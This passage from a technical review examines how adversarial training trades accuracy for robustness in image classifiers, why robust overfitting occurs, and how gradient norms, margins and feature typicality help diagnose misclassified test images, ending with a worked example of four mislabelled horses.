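|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 99.98% | 95.25% | 4.73 points |
| 0.25 | 97.23% | 92.77% | 4.46 points |
| 1.0 | 86.03% | 81.62% | 4.41 points |

From the first row to the last, training accuracy falls by 13.95 points and test accuracy by 13.63, so the gap between them hardly changes. At a radius of 1.0, the network fails to fit about 7,000 training images, far more than wrong labels in CIFAR-10 could plausibly account for.

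Many of the unfitted images appear to be rare but valid. The images that an adversarially trained network got wrong and an ordinary one got right had higher memorisation scores than other images of their class. Sanyal and colleagues also found pairs of very similar training and test images that the ordinary network classified correctly and the adversarially trained one misclassified. The long-tail theory predicts this loss when a network leaves singletons unfitted. The pairs come from a manual search, so they show that the loss occurs but not how much of the 13.63 points it explains. A network with too little capacity to fit so many balls would also lose accuracy on common images.

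### Robust overfitting

When adversarial training runs for too many epochs, the robust error on test images starts to rise while the robust error on training images keeps falling. This is called robust overfitting, and it occurs even on datasets where ordinary training does not cause a similar effect.

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, argue that adversarial training creates its own label noise. It perturbs an image of a horse to make the network less sure of the label, then trains on the result with the label "horse" unchanged. If many such images each have a 90% probability of being a horse, labeling them all "horse" has much the same effect as getting 10% of the labels wrong. The paper proves a lower bound on this noise, with a main term proportional to ε(1 − q), where ε is the perturbation size and q is the average probability that an image belongs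 to its recorded class. Larger perturbations and more ambiguous images should therefore make robust overfitting worse, and did so in the paper's experiments.

To test the effect of perturbed images without adversarial training, Dong and colleagues perturbed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, kept them fixed, and trained a network on them in the ordinary way. With perturbations of 16/255, the test error fell and then rose. It did not rise with unaltered images or with random noise as large as 80/255. Something specific to adversarial perturbations must therefore conflict with the labels.

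Calling that conflict label noise is more debatable. A person would still label nearly all of the perturbed horses "horse", and nobody can observe the true class probabilities, which Dong and colleagues approximate with a network's own predictions. The explanation based on fragile but real features also fits the experiment. If the perturbation adds faint features of a deer, the label "horse" doesn't match those features, even though the image still shows a horse.

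Early stopping works about as well against robust overfitting as standard regularisation does, but the epoch with the best robust accuracy is often not the one with the best accuracy on unaltered images. Dong and colleagues instead replaced the copied labels with the softened predictions of an adversarially trained network, which reduced the overfitting. They also found that a large network's robust error eventually falls again, after more than 1,000 epochs. Ordinary training shows the same second fall, usually when many labels are wrong, which somewhat supports their explanation.

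### Must accuracy and robustness conflict?

Some researchers think the loss of accuracy is unavoidable. One argument for this view is the striped example from the TRADES paper, in which the perfect classifier is sensitive at every input. Sanyal and colleagues object that no classifier could robustly separate the classes in such examples, whereas the distances between classes that Yang and colleagues measured in the standard datasets are large enough for a classifier to be both accurate and robust.

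Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, worked out the conflict for classes that do meet. Let E₀ be a classifier's error rate above the lowest achievable, B_r the share of inputs that are adversarially sensitive at radius r, and E_r the robust error minus the same lowest achievable error rate. For every classifier,

½(E₀ + B_r) ≤ E_r ≤ E₀ + B_r.

Now suppose the more likely class changes from horse to deer and back within a short interval. A classifier that predicts deer there has a boundary at each end, and every input within r of either boundary is sensitive. A classifier that predicts horse throughout avoids both boundaries but misclassifies most inputs in the interval. The most accurate classifier predicts deer in every such interval detectable from the data, while the most robust one predicts horse across the narrowest intervals. Fitting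 wrong labels involves the same trade-off, although the labels here are correct.

The theorem shows that for some radii, no method can achieve the best possible rate for both ordinary and robust error. In one of the paper's examples, the best robust excess error shrinks in proportion to n^(−3/8), where n is the number of training examples, but methods with the best ordinary rate can only achieve n^(−1/3). These differ by a factor of n^(1/24), which is about 1.6 for 50,000 training examples if the constants are equal. So the conflict exists for overlapping classes, but in this example it is mild at realistic sample sizes.

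The losses measured in trained networks are larger. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, examined the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with a standard set of attacks. For 90 of them, published figures give the accuracy of exactly the same architecture after ordinary training:

| Dataset and radius | Models | Mean accuracy, unaltered images | Mean accuracy under attack | Mean gap to ordinary training (exact matches only) |
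|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −7.92 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −4.04 points |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −13.96 points |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −8.52 points |

CIFAR-100 has the largest gap and only a tenth as many training images per class as CIFAR-10. We would expect this if unfitted rare examples caused much of the loss, though having more classes also makes the task harder in other ways. The gaps are approximate because the ordinary and robust models did not always use the same training recipe or data.

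The average accuracy of these robust ImageNet models on unaltered images rose from 60.25% in 2020 to 77.35% in 2024, the year of the newest models, partly because of better architectures. The most robust model reached 78.80% on unaltered images and 62.12% under attack, while the best ordinary model had an accuracy of 91.0%.

More recent work suggests that part of the loss in accuracy comes from the training method. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trains networks with perturbations of several sizes and varies how often they see unaltered images. When a small network, ResNet-18, saw unaltered images more often, its CIFAR-10 accuracy rose from 92.08% to 92.77%, and its accuracy under perturbations of 8/255 rose from 43.45% to 44.85%. The first figure is then only 0.25 points below the 93.02% that Bunzel reports for ordinary training of this architecture.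 The same change made a larger network slightly more accurate, at 94.56%, but lowered its accuracy under attack from 48.27% to 46.63%. Both networks are far less robust than the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, which reaches 75.28% under attack and 93.6% on unaltered images.

Larger training sets should help if rare examples are the problem, because a type that appears once in 50,000 images would appear about 100 times in 5 million. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) applies adversarial training when pre-training CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, and again when tuning LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. It reports state-of-the-art robustness with "broad usefulness" maintained. This is encouraging, but a model can remain useful and still be less accurate than it would be with ordinary training.

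## Are misclassified test inputs themselves sensitive?

When a network labels a test image of a horse "deer", the image's sensitivity to small perturbations may not show why. We can't assume, for example, that stable errors come from unfitted training points and sensitive ones from prediction flips. Several studies have measured sensitivity at individual inputs, but they used different quantities, which can give conflicting results for the same image.

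### Gradient, margin and distance to the right answer

The Jacobian norm measures how fast the network's output changes at the input itself. Each class probability has a slope with respect to each number in the input, and the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared slopes. If every number in the input shifts by a tiny random amount with standard deviation σ, the expected squared change in the probabilities is about σ² times the squared norm.

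The margin is the distance from an input to the nearest point where the network predicts a different class. For a misclassified input, the distance to the nearest point where the network predicts the true class is at least as large as the margin. For example, the misclassified horse might be 0.01 from a region the network labels "dog" and 0.02 from the nearest region it labels "horse".

A user can estimate the norm and the margin for a new image because neither depends on the true label. Computing the distance to the nearest correct prediction requires that label.

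### Sensitivity in networks that fit every training image

Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, trained over 300,000 fully connected networks with randomly chosen settings. The networks were 1 to 65,536 units wide and 2 to 65 layers deep. For most comparisons, they kept only networks that classified every training image correctly, which left 2,160 for CIFAR-10. These networks have no unfitted points, so differences in their test error must come from flips. The small losses remaining on the training images don't explain these differences, because the network that generalised best had a loss many orders of magnitude higher than some that generalised worse.

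On all four datasets, networks with a lower average Jacobian norm on test images tended to have a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. In every comparison between two networks that differed in one respect, the network with the smaller gap also had the lower norm. True labels gave a smaller gap than random labels, and training on small batches gave a smaller gap than training on all the images at once. Augmentation and the choice of non-linear function also affected the gap.

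The correlation is strong, but some of it may reflect the network's confidence. Probabilities change fastest when the network is undecided between classes, so a network that is unsure about many test images will have a high average norm and probably many errors. Novak and colleagues also tried the slopes of the raw class scores, which don't depend on confidence in this way, and found them less predictive of test performance.

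A similar doubt applies to their test of how networks behave near the data. They trained a 20-layer network on MNIST and followed the norm along an ellipse through three training digits. The norm dropped sharply near each digit but stayed about the same along random ellipses. High confidence at the training digits would be enough to cause the drop. But hidden units also switched between their linear pieces less often near the digits. The softmax function has no effect on hidden units, so the network's function probably does bend less near its training data.

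The norm is a less reliable guide for single test images. Novak and colleagues plotted it against the loss for 1,000 test images from each dataset, using five networks that fitted all or practically all of their training images. Most of the images with the highest norms were misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones. Practically all of these errors are flips, so flips can have very high or very low norms.

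### Why the gradient can vanish beside a boundary

Novak and colleagues derived a formula that explains the very low norms. Let p be the probability of the correct class, n the number of classes and M the average squared slope of a class score. If the scores have slopes of about the same size for all classes and inputs, the slope of p is roughly between

√(nM/(n − 1)) · p(1 − p) and √(2M) · p(1 − p).

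The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.001 when p is either 0.999 or 0.001. A confident mistake can therefore have as small a gradient as a confident correct answer.

The boundary does not move when the probabilities saturate in this way, because it depends only on which score is highest. With two classes and nearly linear scores, the margin is the leading class's lead divided by the slope of that lead. Consider two misclassified images:

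| | Lead of the wrong class | Slope of the lead per unit of L2 distance | Jacobian norm | Margin (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 1 | 1 | 0.28 | 1 |
| Image B | 20 | 100 | 0.0000003 | 0.2 |

Image B's gradient is almost a million times smaller than image A's, but image B is five times closer to the boundary. A small gradient norm therefore does not prove that an error is stable, and neither does a failed attack.

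### Errors are usually closer to the boundary

The margin avoids this problem because it measures distance directly. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) used a verifier to find, for each image, the largest L-infinity radius within which the prediction provably stays the same. The verifier could compute this radius almost exactly on a small MNIST network with three layers of 30 units, and the radius was much larger for correctly classified images than for misclassified ones.

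For larger networks they had to use a faster verifier, which gives only a lower bound on the margin. They trained 34 networks in all, and in each one the average bound was higher for correct predictions:

| Network | Test accuracy | Average bound, correct predictions | Average bound, errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, three layers of 30 units | 95.82% | 0.0227 | 0.0056 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 98.62% | 0.0175 | 0.0064 |
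| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 73.66% | 0.0017 | 0.0009 |

These averages come from only ten images of each kind. In the larger networks, the verifier's bounds may also be looser for errors than for correct predictions, which would exaggerate the difference. The results on the small network are exact, so loose bounds don't affect them.

Liu and colleagues proposed rejecting any image whose bound falls below a threshold. For the convolutional MNIST network, a threshold of 0.01 rejected 75% of errors and only 3% of correct predictions. But the network makes only about 138 errors on the 10,000 test images, so the threshold would reject about 104 errors and 296 correct predictions. Roughly three out of four rejected images would therefore be correctly classified. A small margin makes an error more likely, but the network may still classify most small-margin images correctly.

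More recent networks show the same difference. Yan and Weng (2025), in *RAT*, estimated margins by searching for the smallest fast gradient sign step that changes the prediction. Errors generally had smaller margins than correct predictions in two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and in a vision transformer on ImageNet. They also trained a ResNet-18 in three ways: ordinary training, adversarial training with a small radius of 0.001, and a reversed version that perturbed every training image to make it easier to classify.

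| Training | Median margin, correct predictions (L-infinity) | Median margin, errors (L-infinity) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00089 | 0.00017 | 0.829 |
| Adversarial | 0.00334 | 0.00049 | 0.825 |
| Reversed | 0.00025 | 0.00005 | 0.825 |

The AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen error has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen correct prediction. Guessing would give 0.5. The training method changed the margins by a factor of about ten but hardly affected how well they separated errors from correct predictions. A typical error in the adversarially trained network was farther from the boundary than a typical correct prediction in the reversed network, so a margin has to be compared with other margins in the same network.

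Yan and Weng then used both kinds of perturbation in one training method. It pushes the boundary away from training images the network currently gets right and pulls it towards those the network gets wrong. This made errors easier to detect in most of their tests. Since training can move errors closer to the boundary, a small margin can't be a reliable sign of what caused an error.

All the medians in the table are far below 0.031, the usual perturbation radius for CIFAR-10, so most predictions, right or wrong, would count as sensitive at that radius. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, found that in ordinarily trained image networks, nearly every error lies within a small perturbation of a correct prediction. An error within ε of a correct prediction has a margin of at most ε, so nearly every error in these networks is adversarially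 sensitive, whether or not the network fits the nearest training image of the same class. Sensitivity at a fixed ε therefore cannot identify the source of an error. Large stable regions of wrong answers, like the one around the shaggy ponies, must also be rare in such networks.

### Does sensitivity add anything to confidence?

A network is usually less confident when it is wrong, so its predicted class tends to have a smaller lead over the runner-up. If that lead changes at about the same rate everywhere as the input changes, the margin is only another way of measuring the lead. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested a related idea with mild changes instead of worst-case ones. They rotated, brightened, blurred and compressed each image, changed its contrast and added noise. They scored each prediction by how often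 the label stayed the same and how little the confidence changed.

On unaltered data, this score was worse at detecting errors than the probability of the predicted class in every model family tested, including vision transformers. For convolutional networks with fixed features, its AUROC was 0.057 lower, and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

Kalita and Singh explain this with an inequality. For a prediction to flip, the leading score must fall by a and a rival score must rise by b, where a + b is at least the original lead. Since a + b is never more than √2 · √(a² + b²), the length of the total change in the scores must be at least the lead divided by √2, or about 0.71 for a lead of 1. The network's output already contains the lead, so perturbing the image adds information only if the scores of errors move more than those of correct predictions with the same lead. Among images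 with about the same lead, the scores of errors hardly moved more, and the size of the movement predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.515, where chance is 0.5.

This is good evidence about rotations and blur but only indirect evidence about adversarial margins, because the scores may change differently under a worst-case perturbation than under an ordinary one. Yan and Weng report that the margin detected errors better than softmax confidence and other common scores in many of their tests.

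Perturbing an image did help when the network's confidence was misleading. After a gradient attack with a radius of 2/255, Kalita and Singh's score separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83. Confidence scored 0.37, which is below 0.5 because the network tended to be more confident about the attacked images. A detector that works on natural errors may fail on successful adversarial examples, and vice versa.

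The same inequality gives a stability certificate that needs no labels. For each of 999 calibration images, a user measures the largest movement in the scores under the mild changes and multiplies it by √2. The threshold is the 950th smallest of these values. If a new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, there is at most a 5% chance that its lead exceeds the threshold and one of the changes still flips its prediction. The certificate held in all 84 runs, but it can certify wrong predictions as stable as well as right ones.

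Kalita and Singh found that networks classifying retinal scans made many mistakes that persisted under mild changes to the scans. This was partly because class frequencies differed between the training and test data, so the networks predicted some classes too often. Correcting for this closed about 40% of the gap between the networks' accuracy and their much higher consistency. These misclassified scans may still lie close to a decision boundary in an adversarial direction.

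### Margins in the directions in which data vary

Ordinary margins on training images predict test error poorly, because the nearest boundary often lies in a direction in which realistic images never vary. In the earlier example with data on a line, the two classifiers make the same predictions on all realistic inputs, but at the input (1, 0) the margin is 0.0995 for the sloping boundary and 1 for the vertical one. If the distance to the boundary is measured only along the data line, both margins are 1.

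Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023), in *Input margins can predict generalization too*, applied this idea to photographs. They found the directions in which the training images vary most and kept only the first three to eight, depending on the dataset. For the predicted class i and a rival j, the restricted margin is approximately

(fᵢ − fⱼ) / ‖P(∇fᵢ − ∇fⱼ)‖,

where fᵢ and fⱼ are the class scores and P keeps only the part of the gradient that lies along the chosen directions. They improved this estimate by taking small steps towards the boundary and recalculating.

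They tested the method on 550 networks, in eight groups, from a public competition. Every network had been trained until its loss was close to zero. They averaged each network's margins over up to 5,000 correctly classified training images, ranked the networks by that average, and compared the result with the ranking by test accuracy. The average rank correlation was 0.66 for restricted margins and 0.24 for ordinary ones, which means that restricted margins put about 83% of pairs of networks in the right order and ordinary margins about 62%.

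The advantage of restricted margins varied between groups of networks. For one set of convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.80 for restricted margins and 0.03 for ordinary margins. For a set of fully connected networks on a similar dataset, ordinary margins did better, at 0.36 compared with 0.23. Networks of different depths also followed different trends, so a shallow network and a deep one can have the same restricted margin but different accuracy. The doctoral thesis *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (Mouton, 2024) covers only small images and networks with up to about 12 layers, so it is unclear whether the method works for larger models.

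Mouton and colleagues found that margins predicted accuracy less well when measured along directions in which the images vary less, and in one of the two groups they examined, the correlation became negative. The boundary was also much closer in those directions, particularly from about the 100th direction to the 1,000th. This fits the distinction between errors on and off the manifold, but the evidence is rough because a few straight directions only crudely approximate a curved manifold.

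These results rank whole networks by their margins on training images. They don't show whether a restricted margin could identify the source of a single test error.

### Errors with unusual features

Another approach is to test whether misclassified images have unusual features. In *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models*, Shao, Song and Ermon (2020) fitted a mixture of 100 Gaussian distributions to the features that a trained network computes for the CIFAR-100 training images just before its final layer. They then calculated how probable each test image's features were under this mixture. Misclassified images tended to have less probable features than correctly classified ones.

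Modelling the probability of the raw images instead gave almost the same results for errors and correct predictions. Misclassified images are therefore unusual in the features the network has learned to detect, but not obviously strange as pictures. The feature-based measure was about as good as the network's own confidence at finding ordinary mistakes for one architecture, and worse for the other. It did better on adversarial examples, which confidence could not detect reliably.

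Two recent studies found that confidence is hard to improve on for detecting errors. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) measured how far each CIFAR-10 test image's features were from the average for its predicted class. This distance detected errors with an AUROC of 0.822, compared with 0.923 for confidence, and combining the two did worse than confidence alone. The test used a single network and a simple distance measure.

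Shin and Kim tested a more refined distance on ImageNet models, including vision transformers, in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026). They removed the 512 directions in which the features vary most and measured how typical the remainder was of the predicted class, using only training images that the network had classified correctly. On 77 sets of corrupted or unusual test images, adding this measure to confidence raised the average AUROC from 0.8537 to 0.8545 for one transformer and from 0.8318 to 0.8406 for a weaker convolutional network. The gains were small, but the combination was at least as good as confidence alone in 379 of 385 comparisons across five models.

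Shin and Kim call the remainder "off-manifold", but they mean directions in the network's features, not in the pixels. Their method misses confident errors whose features are typical of the wrong class, such as a horse with the features of an ordinary deer, because it compares an image only with training examples of the predicted class. The nearest-point split would compare the horse with training horses instead, but that requires knowing the image's true class.

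A misclassified test image may have unusual features because it belongs to a rare type that the network did not fit, or because it lies far from the training images that the network did fit. We therefore cannot identify the source of an error from unusual features.

### Diagnosing four errors

Finding the cause of a misclassification takes more than one measurement. Suppose a small CIFAR-10 network, trained against perturbations, labels four test horses "deer". All distances are in L-infinity, and ε is 0.031. As before, x̂ is the nearest correctly labelled training horse, and r is its distance from the test horse. To test a possible cause, researchers train 100 networks with the original procedure and 100 with one change, then count how many in each group classify the test horse correctly.

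| Test horse | Does the network fit x̂? | r | Margin | Change in training | Correct before and after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0.30 | At least 0.05 (proved) | Train until x̂ is fitted | 5%, 80% |
| 2 | Yes | 0.25 | At most 0.01 (attack) | Remove a nearby horse with the label "deer" | 10%, 90% |
| 3 | Yes | 0.28 | At least 0.05 (proved) | Add 1,000 photographs of horses in the same pose | 15%, 85% |
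| 4 | No | 0.30 | At most 0.008 (attack) | Train until x̂ is fitted | 5%, 6% |

The first horse is an unfitted-point error by definition, and the proof shows that it is not adversarially sensitive at ε. The retraining result suggests that fitting x̂ would correct the error, but longer training also changes the rest of the network. Repeating the longer training without x̂ would separate the two effects. If only 10% of those networks classify the horse correctly, x̂ accounts for 70 of the 75 percentage points gained. Those 70 points are the influence of x̂ on the test horse under the longer training.

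The second horse is a flip error and is adversarially sensitive. Neither fact is evidence that the wrong label caused the error, since a flip can also come from a badly placed boundary between correctly labelled images. The evidence comes from the retraining result, because the only systematic difference between the two sets of networks is whether they were trained on the mislabelled photograph. This result doesn't show that the label also caused the small margin. To test that, the researchers would have to measure the margin again in the networks trained without the photograph.

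The third horse is also a flip error, but no perturbation within ε changes its prediction, so not all flip errors are adversarially sensitive. Since its margin and that of x̂ add up to at most r, x̂ has a margin of at most 0.23. The new photographs correct the error in most networks, which suggests that the boundary was in the wrong place among realistic horses. To rule out a general benefit from more data, the researchers could add 1,000 horses in other poses. If the share of correct networks then rises only to 20%, the correction depends on the pose.

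The conclusion about stability for the first and third horses depends on the proof, which the researchers could not obtain for a network too large for a verifier to handle.

The fourth horse is ambiguous. Like the first, it is an unfitted-point error in the original network, but fitting x̂ makes no clear difference. A change from 5% to 6% could easily be chance with 100 networks on each side. Most of the retrained networks classify x̂ correctly but still get the test horse wrong, so the error is now a flip error. Perhaps the network doesn't treat the two horses as the same type and x̂ was never relevant, or perhaps fitting x̂ created only a small region classified as "horse" that doesn't reach the test image. The small margin is consistent with both explanations, but it may be the distance to a boundary off the manifold that is unrelated to either. Adding more photographs of similar horses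 could show whether the error is correctable, but not which explanation held in the original network.
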